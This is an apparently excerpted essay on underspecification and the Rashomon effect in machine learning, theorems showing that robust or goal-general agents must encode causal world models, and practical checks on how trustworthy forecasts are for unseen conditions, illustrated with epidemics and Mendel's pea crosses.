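The statistician Leo Breiman noticed in 2001 that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The effect isn't surprising when there are many candidate models. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five predictors for an equation from a list of 30. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman used the effect to argue against statisticians who claimed to model how nature had produced their data. Two of them could each build a model that passed all the standard tests and still reach different conclusions about nature's mechanism.

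Rudin concludes, more optimistically, that when outcomes are noisy, so many models do well that some of the simple ones usually will too. In 2007 Rudin's team began predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Because the power engineers could read that model, they spotted problems in the data, and fixing those made the predictions more accurate. Experts can also see what a readable model will predict in conditions that haven't arisen yet, but its simplicity is no evidence that those predictions will be right. McCormick calls simplicity an assumption, which researchers should state along with the alternatives it excludes.

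D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that large networks have the same problem. They trained the same system repeatedly, often changing only the random seed, and got copies that did equally well on held-out data. But the copies differed in accuracy on stress tests, such as corrupted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. One of the paper's examples, an epidemic in its early phase, has the same ambiguity as diseases A and B.

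McCormick's small 2026 experiment is based on Gregor Mendel's pea crosses. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow seeds with plants that had wrinkled green ones, and all the offspring were round and yellow. When he crossed these hybrids with each other, the next generation was round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this by hereditary factors that each plant receives from both parents. In McCormick's rival theory, two weighted coin tosses determine seed shape and colour regardless of the parents. Each coin has a ¾ chance of giving the more common trait, so the chance of round-yellow is ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, and the theory reproduces the whole ratio exactly.

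The theories make different predictions if someone crosses a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant. Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1.

McCormick trained 60 small networks on simulated offspring of crosses between hybrids, and another 60 on data from four kinds of cross, each labelled, including the one with wrinkled green plants. All 120 then predicted the offspring of a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. To measure disagreement, McCormick added up the differences between each network's four probabilities and the group's average, then averaged the totals over the networks.

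| Networks compared | Trained on one kind of cross | Trained on four labelled kinds |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| Those close to the best test score | 0.095 | 0.029 |

McCormick attributes the improvement to the design of the data, both the labels and the extra crosses. The extra crosses may account for most of it, because the first group had never seen a wrinkled green parent, while the second had seen the cross being tested. The labels still matter because "round yellow" covers both pure-bred and hybrid plants. They look the same, but a pure-bred plant crossed with a wrinkled green one has only round yellow offspring, so the question has no single right answer without a label.

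If the networks in the first group had all applied the 9:3:3:1 ratio to the new cross, each would have been wrong by 0.625 on the scale used to measure their disagreement, more than three times the amount by which they disagreed. A user who saw only that they roughly agreed might have been reassured.

### What a robust decision-maker must know

The evidence so far concerns models that do well in training and fail later. Some theorems instead show what an agent must have learned if it keeps doing well under many changes. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof established much less, because a "model" in their sense could be a rule that responds to every situation in the same way.

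Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result closer to the slogan. Their agent sees part of its environment, makes a decision, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible average. The environment consists of causally related variables, described by a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The shifts are interventions that reset or alter a variable without regard to the others, and random mixtures of these interventions. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't change the environment and that some shifts change which decision is best.

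If the agent decides optimally under all such shifts, its decisions determine the whole graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the score, including variables the agent never sees. The only exceptions are in finely tuned environments. For example, a variable might change how widely the score varies without changing its average, so it would never affect the best decision.

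This example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. A doctor gains a point for isolating an infected patient, loses one for isolating a healthy patient, and otherwise gets nothing, so she should isolate a patient whenever the chance of infection is above one half. We want to find p, the chance that a patient is infected after taking a drug. We tell her that a fraction q of the patients, chosen at random, have been cured and that the rest took the drug, but not which patients are which. The chance of infection is now (1 − q)p. If she stops isolating patients when q passes 0.375, then 0.625 × p must be one half, so p is 0.8. If we repeat this with patients who didn't take the drug and she stops at a different value of q, the drug affects infection.

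If she is only nearly optimal, the result is less precise. If we know only that her regret is never more than 0.1 points, she might switch when the chance of infection is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, so p lies between 0.72 and 0.88. Richens and Everitt prove in general that for small regrets the error grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out low-regret decisions if we know what has changed.

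This theorem is most useful as a reason to doubt a model. Suppose the records show that a symptom and a disease go together, but not which causes the other. A drug that suppresses the symptom will prevent the disease if the symptom causes it, but will leave the disease as common as before if the disease causes the symptom. No learner can guarantee good decisions in both cases from those records alone, however accurately it predicts them. The theorem cannot show that a particular network can be trusted, because it assumes that the agent does well under a huge range of shifts, and whether the network does so is what we wanted to know.

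Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent sees which state it is in. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

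Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with a probability of 0.3. We ask it either to press a red button and then see the door open at most k times in 20 pushes, or to press a blue button and then see it open more than k times. The best choice is blue for k up to 5 and red from 6 onwards. The point where the robot switches therefore reveals the probability, since 6/20 is 0.3. In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

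√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the error bound is about 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) still reveals P to within about 0.02 if its goals have 10,001 steps. The bound is less useful for rare events. For P = 0.01, the first agent's bound is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of the probabilities.

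Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the full state, if δ is below one half. An agent with δ of one half could choose between the buttons by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals are defined by the true states. The agent has to know the odds of reaching those states even if it can't tell when it has reached them. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were defined only by observations, the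 agent wouldn't have to know the underlying world.

### A unique description, but of what?

Each theorem gives a unique description of the environment, within the stated error. For Richens and Everitt, this is the graph and the probabilities, and for Richens and colleagues, it is the probability of each move from state to state. Researchers recover these descriptions from the agent's behavior. The agent may store the information in any coordinates, so its internal states can still have many reformulations.

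The uniqueness also depends on variables or states that the researchers chose beforehand. If they had counted "infected child" and "infected pensioner" as one state, the theorem about goals would have given probabilities for the merged state, provided the merged system still met its assumptions. Cifuentes's observation about goals makes this dependence clear. The uniqueness therefore doesn't give a realist the world's own categories, though a structuralist can be content with a fixed pattern of dependence among stated variables.

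The two theorems also differ in how much an agent must know. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can reach every goal without knowing whether one feature of a state causes another at the same moment, but it would need to know this to cope with interventions on those features. An agent's ability to reach many goals in one environment is therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform in a changed environment than it might seem, and the theorem about reaching goals assumes that the probabilities never change.

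### What each position would ask for

Suppose a city has a network that forecasts influenza well, and officials want to know what will happen if they close the schools for the first time. A realist would ask for evidence that the network represents the causes of infection, such as contacts between children, and that closing schools changes those causes in a known way. An instrumentalist would ask how accurate the network's forecasts were in other cities that closed their schools. A structuralist would ask which relations will still hold after the closure. For example, new infections may still be proportional to S × I, the number of susceptible people times the number of infected people, even if the transmission rate β falls.

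If other cities have closed their schools, realists and instrumentalists should both look at the results. Their positions differ more when there are no results to look at. A realist with good evidence about the causes then has a reason to rely on the forecast. An instrumentalist might accept the same forecast as a bet, but would do better to try the closure in one district first.

The history of medicine gives realists, instrumentalists and structuralists reason to be cautious. In the nineteenth century, many doctors thought that bad air caused epidemics. McCormick notes that foul surroundings did predict disease, and that the sanitary reforms based on this theory often improved health. A realist could have taken the success of the reforms as evidence for bad air. An instrumentalist could have relied on the theory's record, and a structuralist on the stable relation between filth and illness.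 None of them would have expected contaminated water that smelled clean to cause disease. Comparing households with different water supplies helped to distinguish bad air from contaminated water as the cause, and people on any side of the philosophical dispute could have asked for that comparison.

### Disagreement among equally good models

The easiest check is to train many models that do equally well and compare their forecasts for the new conditions. If half of them have learned disease A and half disease B, forecasts of 80 and 37 per cent are a clear warning. But a small sample can easily miss a less common solution. If one successful training run in twenty produces it, ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of missing it, and 60 runs have about a 5 per cent chance. Rudin reports that for some simple kinds of model, such as small decision trees, researchers can now list every model that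 does well instead of sampling a few.

Even a complete list covers only one kind of model, and this check can't detect a mistake that all the models share. The pea-plant networks could all have given the same wrong ratio. Forecasting models that all group children with pensioners will make the same prediction about a school closure, whether or not it is right.

### Interventions

An intervention can distinguish rival models before the new conditions arrive. If a city halves the contacts between people, β halves. Under disease A the growth rate falls from 0.1 to 0, so infections level off. Under disease B it falls to −0.15, and infections halve about every five days. A week or two of data would be enough to tell the two diseases apart, which the earlier counts could not do, and hardly anyone would have been infected by then.

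An experiment in which people halve their contacts shows the effect of that change, but it may not show what happens when they also start wearing masks. It also doesn't show which contacts matter, so a city that halved everyone's contacts equally would still not know what closing only the schools would do. Researchers can also change a network's internal states to learn which ones it uses to make its forecast. But this wouldn't show whether a state that tracks infections today will track only the number of tests once testing becomes common.

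### Held-out regimes

Researchers can hold back whole cities, hospitals or seasons during training and then test the model on them. This is much closer to the intended use than holding back random cases from the same place. It also catches mistakes that several networks share, because it compares the model's predictions with real data rather than with another network's output.

The number of regimes limits what the test can establish, however many cases each contains. If a model succeeds in all ten held-out cities, the failure rate for cities of that kind could still be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Even that figure assumes that the next city resembles the first ten, which it may not if, for example, it closes its schools and none of them did. And if engineers keep revising the model until it passes, the held-out cities have in effect become training data.

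### Known symmetries

Some rules hold for a system regardless of its other details. In the simple epidemic model, the numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people always add up to the total population, and swapping the names of two identical towns shouldn't change either forecast. A network that breaks these rules is wrong, and researchers can test for this using invented inputs, even though nobody knows the true outcomes. This check is the only one of the four that needs neither a second model nor new measurements to show that a forecast for unseen conditions is wrong.

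But passing proves little, since diseases A and B both obey these rules. A symmetry may also fail in the new conditions. In the simple model, doubling a town's population and its infections leaves the percentages unchanged. But if the town still has only one hospital, the death rate changes, and a network with that symmetry built in would wrongly predict that it stays the same.

All these checks depend on what people thought to record. If the city's data never include age, researchers can't hold out an outbreak among children, and every model they compare will merge it with other outbreaks. They could still discover the problem if they closed the schools in one district and the forecast failed there. But they couldn't tell from the failure alone that the missing variable was age.
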